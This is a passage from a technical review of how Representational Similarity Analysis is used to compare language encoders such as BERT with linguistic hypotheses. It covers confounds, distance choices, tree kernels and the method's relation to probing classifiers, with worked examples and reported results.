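Rogue dimensions sometimes matter to a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set units to zero one at a time and found that those dominating cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, got a different result with eight newer language models of 7 to 14 billion weights. When they set all the outlying units in the last layer to zero, a few dozen at most, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from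 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random units never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlying units made common words such as "the" more likely. Removing them therefore discards something most of these models use, but few researchers who compare encoders on syntax or meaning want a score that mainly reflects word frequency.

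Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used the rank-based distance and justified it with a check on BERT's vectors. They treated the 768 numbers in each word's vector as a sample and tested it for normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test. Across four sets of sentences, with about 60,000 vectors in total, between 99.89% and 100% failed. When they drew 300 of the 768 numbers at random from each vector, only 47 to 49% failed. Departures from normality are harder to detect in a smaller sample, but a few extreme units would also produce roughly this drop, since any one unit has a 39% chance of being among the 300. Plots of individual vectors each showed at least one large outlier. These outliers are a better argument for ranks than non-normality, which alone would not make cosine distance wrong.

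### Features that vary together in the stimuli

A badly chosen set of sentences can produce a match between unrelated systems, even with a perfect distance measure. For example, an artificial encoder with a single unit that counts words could match a hypothesis matrix based on differences in the number of embedded clauses, if the longer sentences in the set also have more embedded clauses.

| Sentence | Words | Embedded clauses |
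|---|---|---|
| The dog barked. | 3 | 0 |
| Ann said that the dog barked. | 6 | 1 |
| Bob thinks that Ann said that the dog barked. | 9 | 2 |
| Eve knows that Bob thinks that Ann said that the dog barked. | 12 | 3 |

The encoder's distances are 3, 6, 9, 3, 6 and 3, and the hypothesized distances are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. The lists are proportional, so the RSA score is 1 with Pearson's coefficient. The encoder would produce the same distances if every word were "dog", so this score does not show that it represents syntax.

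The match disappears when length and embedding vary independently. "The old dog barked" and "Ann said dogs bark" both have four words, but only the second contains an embedded clause. The same is true of the nine-word sentences "The old brown dog barked loudly at the postman" and "The old man next door said the dog barked". With ten sentences of each of these four kinds, the score is −0.03.

Sentence length and clause embedding remain confounded when sentences are sampled at random from ordinary text, because embedded clauses add words there too. Resampling the stimuli, as Schütt and colleagues recommend, does not help either, because the spurious match will generalise to new sentences if length and embedding are correlated throughout the language.

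The main dispute about such confounds concerns vision. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that RSA has led to contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of image-recognition networks with the primate visual system. Researchers often treat networks with high scores as good models of biological vision, yet these networks fail to account for most of psychologists' experiments on human vision. The group's workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, uses simulations to show how easily high scores can arise. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely more on studies that manipulate images in ways a theory suggests.

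Simulations of this kind show that a confound can produce a high score, but not that one did so in any particular study. Some evidence suggests that training partly protects against confounds. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks trained to classify images by one feature, such as shape, when another, such as texture, varied along with it. RSA remained most sensitive to the feature the network had learned to report, even when the two features were fairly strongly correlated. Language encoders, however, learn to predict words, and nearly every feature of a sentence helps with that, so no single target feature stands out.

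Lepori and McCoy dealt with confounds by matching their stimuli. They wanted to know whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than another noun in the sentence. They used a small grammar to generate sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly". Any noun could fill either position, so the set also contained "The cars by the doctors are ugly", and the two nouns in a sentence were always both singular or both plural. This kept the choice of nouns and grammatical number from biasing the comparison towards either noun. However, the sentences are short, artificial and built on a few patterns, so the results may not hold for newspaper text.

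### Features that take up more of the variance

Vectors can encode two features equally clearly even though one affects the distances far more. For example, an encoder might have two units, where the first is 3 for a question and −3 for a statement, and the second is 1 for a sarcastic sentence and −1 for a sincere one. A probe could recover both features without error. With one sentence of each of the four kinds, Euclidean distance and Pearson's coefficient, the RSA score is 0.998 for a matrix based only on questions and statements, and −0.44 for a matrix based only on sarcasm. If the first unit were 1 for a question and −1 for a statement instead, each matrix would score 0.50.

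Real networks develop such imbalances without being designed to. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment with small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. One of the hard features was whether the sum of several inputs was odd or even. Two networks that computed this kind of feature, for different sets of inputs, looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. The experiment used Euclidean distance, which depends on variance, so other distances might show a weaker effect.

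If language encoders have the same bias, RSA would give higher scores to properties that are easy to compute, such as punctuation or the presence of a particular word, than to harder ones, such as the scope of a negation. A low score for a hypothesis about complex structure would then be weak evidence that the structure is absent. The networks in the experiment were tiny compared with BERT and were trained on labels, so it is uncertain how far the bias carries over.

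Duplicating units can also change the score. If one encoder stores a feature in a single unit and another stores it in 50 identical ones, the feature contributes 50 times as much to the second encoder's squared Euclidean distances. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concludes that two systems built on the same axes can have arbitrarily different dissimilarity matrices if they repeat those axes different numbers of times. It adds that the process of recording from a brain can create this imbalance, because electrodes and voxels sample different kinds of neurons unevenly. Standardising the units would not correct the imbalance, since each of the 50 copies would still count as a separate unit.

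### Same behaviour with different geometry, and the reverse

A high RSA score does not prove that two systems work in the same way, though researchers often take it as a sign that they do. Two networks can detect errors in subject-verb agreement using different computations. Each should flag an error when exactly one of the subject and verb is plural, as in "the dogs barks". Network A has one unit that is 1 if at least one of them is plural and another that is 1 if both are, and it subtracts the second from the first. Network B has one unit for "only the subject is plural" and one for "only the verb is plural", and it adds them.

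| Sentence | Units in A | Units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| The dog bark. | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| The dogs barks. | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| The dogs bark. | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give matching answers for every sentence. In A, the two incorrect sentences have identical vectors and the two correct ones are farthest apart. In B it is the other way round. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the RSA score with Euclidean distances and Spearman's coefficient is −1.

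This task is a version of the XOR problem, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. *What shapes feature representations?* uses XOR to explain why networks trained on the same nonlinear task can have low scores with each other. It also reports that actual networks trained on XOR had positive scores, and that training on the same task generally raised similarity. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have completely opposed representations, but this is not typical.

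The converse, a score of 1 for networks with different outputs, is easier to construct. A third network could have A's two units but output only the second, which detects sentences in which both words are plural. Its matrix would be identical to A's, so the score would be 1, but the outputs would differ for three of the four sentences. RSA compares only the vectors, not what later layers do with them.

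An RSA score can also stay the same when the underlying relationship changes. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) includes a simulation of two brain regions that respond to properties of a stimulus, some captured by a model of the stimulus and some missed by it. The simulation varied how similarly the two regions responded to each kind of property. RSA scores stayed flat throughout, both between each region and the model and between the two regions.

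In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) warn that RSA is sensitive to signals that may have no bearing on a model's behaviour. Claims about function therefore need an experiment that changes the network and measures its behaviour. They used RSA to find which layers change when BERT learns a new task, then held the lower layers fixed during training to see how many layers had to change for good performance. They also pretrained BERT from scratch three times and averaged the scores, which reduces the influence of random variation in any one training run.

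### Controls for nuisance features

When researchers cannot match the stimuli, they can measure the unwanted feature and adjust for it. They build a dissimilarity matrix for it, such as the difference in length between every two sentences, and fit a regression over all pairs:

encoder distance = b₀ + b₁ × syntax distance + b₂ × length distance + remainder

The coefficient b₁ estimates how the encoder's distances change with syntax when the difference in length stays the same. The corresponding correlation is the partial correlation. If r(E,S), r(E,L) and r(S,L) are the RSA scores between encoder and syntax, encoder and length, and syntax and length, it equals

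(r(E,S) − r(E,L) × r(S,L)) / √((1 − r(E,L)²)(1 − r(S,L)²))

Suppose the encoder scores 0.50 with syntax and 0.70 with length, and the score between syntax and length is 0.60. The partial correlation between the encoder and syntax, controlling for length, is (0.50 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64), or 0.14, so most of the apparent match with syntax could be due to length. Tests must resample whole sentences, as in ordinary RSA.

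Regression can also reveal a feature that a larger one masks. In the encoder with units for questions and sarcasm, the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the two units' contributions. Coding each feature as 1 or −1 and regressing the encoder's squared distances on those of both features gives coefficients of exactly 9 for questions and 1 for sarcasm, even though sarcasm scored −0.44 on its own.

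The adjustment works only if syntax and length distances are not perfectly correlated across the sentences. For the four sentences about the barking dog, they are, so the denominator is zero and the partial correlation is undefined. The nuisance matrix must also match how length affects the encoder's representations. If the difference between 3 and 6 words affects them more than the difference between 23 and 26, a matrix of plain differences in word count leaves in some of the effect of length, which can then be attributed to syntax. If part of what syntax and length share is an effect of syntax, the adjustment removes that too and makes the score too low.

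Lepori and McCoy controlled for one nuisance feature without regression. BERT's vector for a verb depends heavily on whether the verb is "is" or "are", so they included the verb's own fixed word vector in every hypothesis they tested. One hypothesis added the subject, another added the competing noun, and a null hypothesis added a random noun from outside the sentence. Because the verb contributed to every score, the researchers interpreted only the differences between scores.

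It also helps to repeat an analysis with several distances, provided they are different enough. Parupudi found that cosine and correlation similarity ranked sentence pairs in almost the same order for every encoder and dataset, so agreement between those two does not show that a result is robust to the choice of distance. Comparing results from cosine distance on standardised vectors, a rank-based distance and Euclidean distance is a more demanding test.

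An untrained baseline shows how much of a score comes from the input and the network's design. A network with random weights receives the same sentences, so its vectors can still reflect their length and the words they share. In *What shapes feature representations?*, untrained image networks had some similarity to trained ones. But the baseline does not control for outlying units, which Macocco and colleagues found emerge early in training. A network with random weights lacks these units, so the gap between trained and untrained scores can include their effect.

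## Testing which linguistic structure an encoder's geometry follows

A linguistic theory does not come with vectors or measurements, so researchers compare it with an encoder by writing a rule that assigns a dissimilarity to every pair of stimuli. They put these values in a hypothesis matrix and then run RSA as usual.

The simplest rules sort stimuli into classes. If the theory is that part of speech organises an encoder's vocabulary, the distance between "dog" and "cat" is 0 because both are nouns, and the distance from either to "eat" is 1. Other rules use a number, such as the difference in depth between two sentences' syntax trees. Both kinds of rule produce a matrix that leaves out nearly everything else about the stimuli, such as "dog" being closer in meaning to "cat" than to "table". An encoder whose vectors reflect anything beyond the theory cannot match the matrix perfectly, so low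 scores are normal. They become informative when researchers compare them with the scores of other hypotheses or of an untrained network.

### Turning syntax trees into distances

Two sentences can have equally deep trees but quite different structures. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) compared whole trees using a tree kernel, a similarity measure that Michael Collins and Nigel Duffy introduced in 2002.

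A syntax tree divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller parts, ending with a part-of-speech label above each word. In the tree for "the apple", a noun phrase (NP) splits into a determiner (D) and a noun (N), D leads to "the", and N leads to "apple". Each of these three steps is a rule. A fragment is any connected piece of the tree made of complete rules, and this tree has six:

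- D → the
- N → apple
- NP → D N
- NP → D N, with "the" below D
- NP → D N, with "apple" below N
- the whole tree

The kernel counts the fragments that two trees share. The trees for "the apple" and "the car" share three. To keep shared words from counting as shared syntax, Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every word with the same placeholder, which makes these two trees identical.

"The red apple" still differs, because its top rule is NP → D A N, with A for the adjective. It has 11 fragments and shares only two with "the apple", a determiner above a word and a noun above a word. Larger trees have more fragments to share, so the normalised kernel divides the shared count K by the geometric mean of each tree's count with itself:

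K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √(K(T₁, T₁) × K(T₂, T₂))

For this pair, K′ is 2/√(6 × 11), or 0.25. The distance is 1 − K′, or 0.75.

A discount, λ, reduces the weight of larger fragments by counting a fragment made of k rules as λᵏ instead of 1. With λ = ½, the three one-rule fragments of "the apple" count ½ each, the two two-rule fragments ¼ each, and the whole tree ⅛, for a total of 2.125. The total for "the red apple" is 3.19, and the two fragments the phrases share add up to 1. The discount raises the phrases' similarity, K′, to 0.38.

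Software can calculate K without listing the fragments. It assigns a value C to every pair of nodes, one from each tree, and adds up these values. If the rules at the two nodes differ, C is 0. If they match and lead directly to a word, C is λ. If they match and lead to further nodes, C is λ times the product of (1 + C) over each pair of corresponding children. For "the apple" compared with itself at λ = 1, K is 1 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 6, which matches the number of fragments listed above.

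At λ = 1, large fragments dominate because a long sentence contains so many of them, and two long sentences count as similar only if they share large fragments. Lowering λ to ½ gives more weight to the smallest fragments, many of which are just part-of-speech labels.

### Three kinds of sentence vector against the trees

In their English experiment, Chrupała and Alishahi used 2,002 sentences from a treebank, a collection of text that annotators have labeled by hand with syntax trees. The sentences came from blogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and question-and-answer sites, and they form about two million pairs.

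The experiment compared the trees with three kinds of sentence vector. The first was a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in the sentence. The second came from InferSent, a 2017 encoder that learned from labelled examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The third was the CLS vector from each of BERT-large's 24 layers. Chrupała and Alishahi also tested copies of InferSent and BERT with random weights. The scores are Pearson coefficients, and "best layer" is the BERT layer that scored highest in that condition.

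| Sentence vectors | λ = ½, untrained | λ = ½, trained | λ = 1, untrained | λ = 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (no training involved) | 0.18 | – | −0.01 | – |
| InferSent | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large, last layer | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| BERT-large, best layer | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.18 |

The results are clearer at λ = 1, where trained BERT scores 0.18 and neither the word counts nor the untrained networks score above zero. The match on larger pieces of structure therefore comes from training.

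At λ = ½, the bag of words outscores the last layer of trained BERT, and InferSent gets most of its score even without training. Word counts indicate which parts of speech a sentence contains, since "the" is a determiner wherever it occurs. When small fragments weigh more, that information may be enough for a moderate score, even without word order. Sentence length could also contribute, since it affects both the trees and the vectors and the experiment did not adjust for it.

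The gain from training is therefore more informative than the raw score. For BERT's best layer, the gain is 0.18 at λ = ½ and 0.25 at λ = 1. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend looking at the difference between trained and untrained scores because, in a preliminary experiment on arithmetic expressions, an untrained network scored well below zero, so the raw score after training understated the improvement.

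The trained scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on λ and on whether the researchers used plain RSA or a variant with a fitted regression, and then declined. They concluded that the final layers increasingly encode things other than syntax. This is plausible, but they used cosine distance, so rogue dimensions like those Timkey and van Schijndel found in a smaller BERT could also explain part of the decline. A layer could also encode the sentence's structure outside the CLS vector.

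*Wave to Syntax* (2023) later applied the kernel to models of spoken language, again with λ = ½ and the words removed, using the regression variant.

### Competing hypotheses about BERT

Chrupała and Alishahi compared several encoders with one theory, whereas Lepori and McCoy compared one encoder, the 12-layer version of BERT, with several theories. Lepori and McCoy wanted to know which other words in a sentence most influence a given word's vector.

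Each hypothesis about a verb concatenates the verb's fixed word vector with that of one noun, which is either the subject, the other noun in the sentence or a random noun. The word vectors come from GloVe, a 2014 method that derives them from the words each word tends to occur with. Each GloVe vector here has 300 numbers, so each sentence gets a 600-number vector, and the distances between these vectors fill the hypothesis's matrix. GloVe captures degrees of similarity that a 0-or-1 rule would miss. For example, a sentence about doctors counts as closer to one about lawyers than to one about cars.

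The first experiment used BERT's last-layer vectors for the verbs "is" and "are" in two sets of about 1,860 sentences each. In one set, a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The doctors by the cars are ugly". In the other, a relative clause separated them, as in "The doctors that helped the lawyers are tall". The second experiment, on pronouns, had the same design. The table gives the scores for both.

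| Vector taken from BERT | Grammatically linked noun | Other noun in the sentence | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Reflexive pronoun ("himself") | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary pronoun ("him") | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

In both sets of verb sentences, the subject scored higher than the other noun even though the other noun was closer to the verb, so distance cannot explain the result. But the subject was always the first noun in the sentence, and BERT might favour first nouns.

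The pronoun experiment removes this ambiguity. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" must refer to the politician, the second noun. If "him" replaces "himself", it can't refer to the politician, which leaves the person, the first noun, as the only candidate in the sentence. The correct noun scored higher in both kinds of sentence. A general preference for first nouns can't explain this result, because it would favor the wrong noun in the "himself" sentences. Nor can a preference for nearby nouns, which would favor the wrong noun in the "him" sentences.

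This rules out any single preference for position, but not a positional rule that depends on the pronoun. All the sentences in each set follow one pattern, so a rule that matches "himself" with the nearer noun and "him" with the farther one would produce the same scores as the grammatical rule, which concerns clauses. Telling the two rules apart would require sentences in which they disagree.

In their third experiment, Lepori and McCoy asked which word most influences BERT's vector for a whole sentence, again the CLS vector. Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of links between words, with the main verb as the head on which everything else depends. This time each hypothesis was the GloVe vector for a single word, and the null hypothesis used a verb that was not in the sentence.

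| Example | Verb | Subject | Subject's adjective | Object | Object's adjective | Absent verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painter swims. | 0.221 | 0.104 | – | – | – | −0.034 |
| The happy politician talks. | 0.218 | 0.113 | 0.148 | – | – | 0.010 |
| The person moves a lamp. | 0.301 | 0.113 | – | 0.185 | – | 0.017 |
| A scary lawyer likes the red chair. | 0.313 | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

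The verb scored highest in every set, by a wide margin, as dependency grammar would suggest. Lepori and McCoy could not explain why objects scored higher than subjects.

One possible reason is that the third experiment used a separate list of ten words for each position. In the first two, any noun could fill either position, so the competing hypotheses used the same nouns. The distances in GloVe and BERT may match more closely for one list of ten words than for another, whatever the words' grammatical role. That could put objects ahead of subjects and account for part of the verb's lead. Repeating the experiment with many different lists would show how much of these differences comes from the choice of words.

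### What the differences establish

Only the differences between scores within a row are informative, because most of each score comes from the verb's own vector, which makes up half of every hypothesis. Even the random noun, which has nothing to do with the sentence, scores 0.440, so the subject hypothesis's score of 0.524 doesn't mean that the subject accounts for about half of the verb's vector. Lepori and McCoy do not compare rows, because the sentences differ in structure, so the subject's smaller lead after a relative clause (0.016) than after a prepositional phrase (0.046) isn't evidence that relative clauses weaken the link between subject and verb.

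Comparing the two real nouns with each other is also safer than comparing them with a random noun, because both real nouns agree with the verb in number. If the random nouns did not, the real ones would have an advantage unrelated to which noun was used.

To test whether the differences were reliable, the researchers drew 100 samples of 200 sentences from each set (50 for the smallest set) and noted which hypothesis scored higher in each sample. They then used a sign test to calculate how likely a count at least that lopsided would be if each hypothesis had an even chance of scoring higher. If one hypothesis scores higher in at least 67 of the 100 samples, the two-sided p-value is below 0.001. All the differences between columns in the first two experiments met this threshold.

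This p-value is easy to misread. All 100 samples come from the same set of about 1,860 sentences, so any two samples share around 21 sentences and each sentence appears in about 11 samples. More importantly, a researcher can draw as many samples as they like without collecting any new data. If the subject hypothesis wins in 60% of samples, the p-value is 0.057 with 100 samples and below one in a billion with 1,000, even though the sentences and the encoder are the same.

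The test therefore measures how consistently the difference reappears when one resamples these sentences, not whether it would hold for other nouns, other sentence patterns or another copy of BERT trained from different random weights. Agreement across the four sets in the first two experiments is better evidence that the difference generalizes, because the sets differ in structure and in the kind of word under study.

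A permutation test instead checks whether the score depends on matching the right items with each other. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used one on Gemma 2, a Google language model with about two billion weights. They took 18 expressions for water in various states, such as "snow" and "boiling water", and the corresponding temperatures in degrees Celsius. Within each domain they calculated the differences between pairs of vectors, such as "icy water" to "boiling water" or 1 to 100 °C. They then used RSA to compare the pattern of these differences across the two domains, which gave a score of 0.62.

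Shuffling the labels so that words and temperatures no longer matched gave an average score of 0.31. This chance level is not near 0 because two differences that share a word resemble each other however the words and temperatures are matched. The true score was still well above the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.0002). The random noun in Lepori and McCoy's experiments provides a similar baseline by showing how high a score can be when the noun is irrelevant.

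### Syntax in the vocabulary during training

Some grammatical information is available before an encoder combines any words. A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its vocabulary embedding, and the layers compute everything else from these vectors. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used RSA to follow these vectors through training. They analysed published checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, from two text-generating models: 153 from Pythia (12 billion weights) and 186 from OLMo (7 billion weights).

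They used a rank-based distance between embeddings and compared the matrices with Kendall's coefficient. Their grammatical hypotheses were:

- **Part of speech.** The distance is 0 for two words that share a part of speech and 1 otherwise. A word such as "run" can be both a noun and a verb, so it can be at distance 0 from both "dog" and "eat", which are at distance 1 from each other. No set of points has exactly these distances, but a rank correlation depends only on their order.
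- **Wiktionary tags.** The distance is 0 for words that share a label in the online dictionary, such as "transitive" or "informal".
- **Verb classes.** The distance is 0 for verbs in the same class of VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the kinds of sentence they can appear in.
- **Part of speech and tags combined.** The distance is 0 if two words share both, 0.25 if they share only a part of speech, and 0.5 if they share only a tag.
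- **Random classes.** This control has as many classes as VerbNet, of the same sizes, but with randomly chosen words.

They also compared the embeddings with human ratings of how similar words are in meaning.

In Pythia, the match with each of the first three hypotheses peaked after roughly 15% of training, then fell slightly and levelled off. The match with one set of human ratings was close to its final value within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. OLMo's results were similar, except that its match with part of speech kept rising. The combined hypothesis matched best, and its match grew more steadily than the others. Part of its lead may be an artefact of how ties are scored. Some versions of Kendall's coefficient penalise ties, and the combined hypothesis produces fewer of them because it has four possible distances instead of two.

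The human ratings also showed that Pythia distinguishes similar words, such as "car" and "truck", from merely related ones, such as "car" and "road", which GloVe largely fails to do. By the end of training, Pythia's correlation was 0.56 with ratings of similar pairs and 0.21 with ratings of related pairs, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe.

The embeddings kept changing after the early peak. After step 20,000, the words that moved closest together were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits". Words of similar frequency rank also moved closer together throughout training. The 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting positions, but rarer words kept some trace of theirs to the end.

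Word frequency is the main obstacle to interpreting the grammatical results. Determiners, pronouns and prepositions are among the most common words in English, so an encoder that grouped words only by frequency would partly match a part-of-speech matrix. Papadimitriou and Prince say that their design cannot separate the effects of frequency and part of speech. A regression on a frequency matrix and a part-of-speech matrix could at least estimate their separate contributions.

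### Tests on larger models

The early experiments on whole sentences used encoders with at most a few hundred million weights. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested DeepSeek-V3, a text-generating model with 671 billion weights. They used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

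Like RSA, their measure compares relations within one set of sentences with relations within another, but it considers only nearest neighbours instead of all the distances. For the first sentence of each pair, they found its nearest neighbour among the other first sentences. They then checked how close the partners of those two sentences were to each other among the second sentences, and repeated this in the other direction. The result is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

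The result was above 0.7 in every layer when they represented a sentence by concatenating its last six token vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged those vectors. It was 0 for randomly matched sentences. Averaging discards token position, and the drop suggests that studies using mean pooling, including Abdou and colleagues', detect less syntax than the layers contain.

For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues then averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and removed the component along that average from the sentence's vector. This considerably reduced the similarity between sentences with the same syntax. When they instead used the average of the sentence's translations into six languages, which represents its meaning, syntactic similarity barely changed. Results were broadly similar in two smaller models. However, sentences with the same sequence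 of parts of speech also have the same number of words, and none had more than ten, so some of the similarity could come from length.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, directly compared the effects of syntax and meaning. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two altered versions. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the syntax, and "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the syntax but reverses the roles. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Persimmon (8 billion), all released between 2018 and 2023. They standardised every unit before calculating cosine similarity.

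In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive with the same meaning was. This held for most of the 94 sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of 77 to 91% in Llama 2 and higher ranges in the others. The interval comes from resampling separate sets of sentences, so it is better evidence than Lepori and McCoy's sign test that the result would hold for new sentences of this kind. In contrast, 117 people who rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs judged the passive closer.

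However, the reversed sentence contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", so the models' vectors might reflect the words rather than the syntax. Denning and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment with 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". They grouped sentence pairs by how many grammatical features differed and, within each group, compared pairs in which the same person was the giver with pairs in which the roles were reversed.

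In every model, similarity fell as more features differed. Matching roles made pairs more similar in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon when one feature differed, but not in any model when two or three differed. People rated pairs with matching roles as more similar in all three cases. The added words still vary with the construction, so the experiment can't fully separate syntax from vocabulary, but it confirms that roles have little influence on the distances.

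The models still contain some information about the roles. BERT's layers have attention heads, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words. Denning and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights of one head, and it could tell matching from reversed roles 79% of the time.

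## How the method compares with probing classifiers

Probes were already the usual tool for studying encoders when RSA reached NLP, and Abdou and colleagues recommended RSA by contrasting it with probes. To train a probe for parts of speech, researchers run an encoder on hand-tagged sentences and save the vector for each word, keeping the encoder's weights fixed. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each tag as Ah + b, where h is the word's vector, A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants, and predicts the tag with the highest score. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the widely used Penn Treebank has 45 tags, so A contains about 46,000 weights. Researchers fit these weights on the training sentences and report accuracy on other sentences.

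A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe first passes the vector through one or more extra layers, which lets it use combinations of units that a linear probe cannot. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained both kinds on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer. The linear probe reached 97.2%, and an MLP with one hidden layer 97.3%.

Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging needs a baseline, because many English words nearly always have the same tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, got 93.7% with an MLP probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context. A probe can therefore get most of its accuracy from word identity alone.

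### What a linear transformation does to each measure

Suppose someone replaces every vector h with Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, M⁻¹, turns the new vectors back into the old ones. Any linear probe on the old vectors has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights AM⁻¹ instead of A:

(AM⁻¹)(Mh) + b = Ah + b

Suppose we multiply every vector an encoder produces by an invertible matrix M. A linear probe with weights W on the original vectors gives the same answer for every word as a probe with weights WM⁻¹ on the new ones, so the highest accuracy a linear probe can achieve stays the same. However, the distance between two sentence vectors u and v changes from ‖u − v‖ to ‖M(u − v)‖. These distances are equal for all pairs only if M is a rotation or reflection.

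For example, an encoder might have two units. The first is 0 for the present tense and 1 for the past, and the second is 0 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one. With one sentence of each of the four kinds, a threshold on the first unit recovers tense without error, and a threshold on the second recovers number. Multiplying the first unit by ten moves the threshold for tense from 0.5 to 5 and leaves both probes perfect, but it substantially changes the RSA scores, computed here with Euclidean distance and Pearson's coefficient.

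| Property | Probe accuracy, before and after | RSA score before | RSA score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 100% | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| Number | 100% | 0.98 | −0.48 |

The argument that a probe's accuracy does not depend on scale applies only to probes without regularisation (a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting). If the direction that encodes tense is stretched tenfold, a probe can decode tense with a weight one tenth as large, which reduces a penalty on squared weights to a hundredth of its previous value. Tense therefore becomes easier for a regularised probe to decode, and the probe's accuracy can depend on scale.

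Whether the stretch should matter depends on the research question. Like the changes that CCA ignores, it leaves the same information available to the next layer, but it affects which sentences lie close together.

### The advantages claimed for RSA

Abdou and colleagues argue that RSA doesn't require large training samples and isn't prone to overfitting. They add that it avoids the ceiling on classification accuracy and makes comparisons between models and kinds of data more transparent.

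RSA has no weights to train, so it needs no training set. Lepori and McCoy calculated each of their scores on at most 200 sentences, whereas Hewitt and Liang's full training set had 39,832. But some probes also work with less training data. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the training set, accuracy on parts of speech did not fall much, though accuracy at finding each word's head in the dependency tree fell considerably. RSA also reduces the need for annotation, but only when it compares two encoders, or an encoder with measurements of people, because comparing an encoder with syntax trees still requires the trees.

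The claim that RSA avoids overfitting is correct in a narrow sense, because RSA fits no parameters. A linear probe on 1,024 units can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, for up to 1,025 vectors in general position. Its accuracy on a training set that small is therefore meaningless, and researchers must test it on new data.

Researchers who try several layers, distances or kernels and report the highest score are using the same data to select the result and to report it, which can inflate the score. Chrupała and Alishahi reported the score of the best of BERT's 24 layers. Abdou and colleagues listed the three pairs of BERT layers with the strongest correlations, out of 276. If 24 layers all had a true score of 0.30, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 24 would average about 0.34. Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated,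 so the real inflation is probably smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and reporting its score on another.

The ceiling on accuracy is a problem for probes. Two classifiers can both reach 100% accuracy, one separating A from B and the other C from D, even if A and B are much farther apart than C and D. This happens in BERT as well as in the artificial encoder with the stretched unit. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, found that a linear classifier could decode each of the most prominent features of their sentences perfectly from every layer, although the features differed widely in their effect on distances. Probing studies can avoid this ceiling by using measures other than accuracy.

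RSA's strongest advantage over probing is that it compares systems directly. Two encoders can match on every probe and still arrange sentences differently, as the original and stretched encoders do. One could train separate regressions to predict reading times from BERT's vectors and from word counts, then compare their errors on new sentences. This would show whether the vectors or the counts predict reading times better, but not which of the two arranges the sentences more as the reading times do.

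Whole syntax trees are also awkward targets for a classifier. Chrupała and Alishahi point out that predicting them requires complex machinery, so the analysis may end up no simpler than the network under study. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, avoids this by predicting distances between words. As Merchant and colleagues describe it, the probe learns a matrix B such that ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² approximates the distance between words i and j in the dependency tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors. Like RSA, the probe compares two sets of distances, but it learns how to weight directions in the vector space.

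### An experiment with arithmetic expressions

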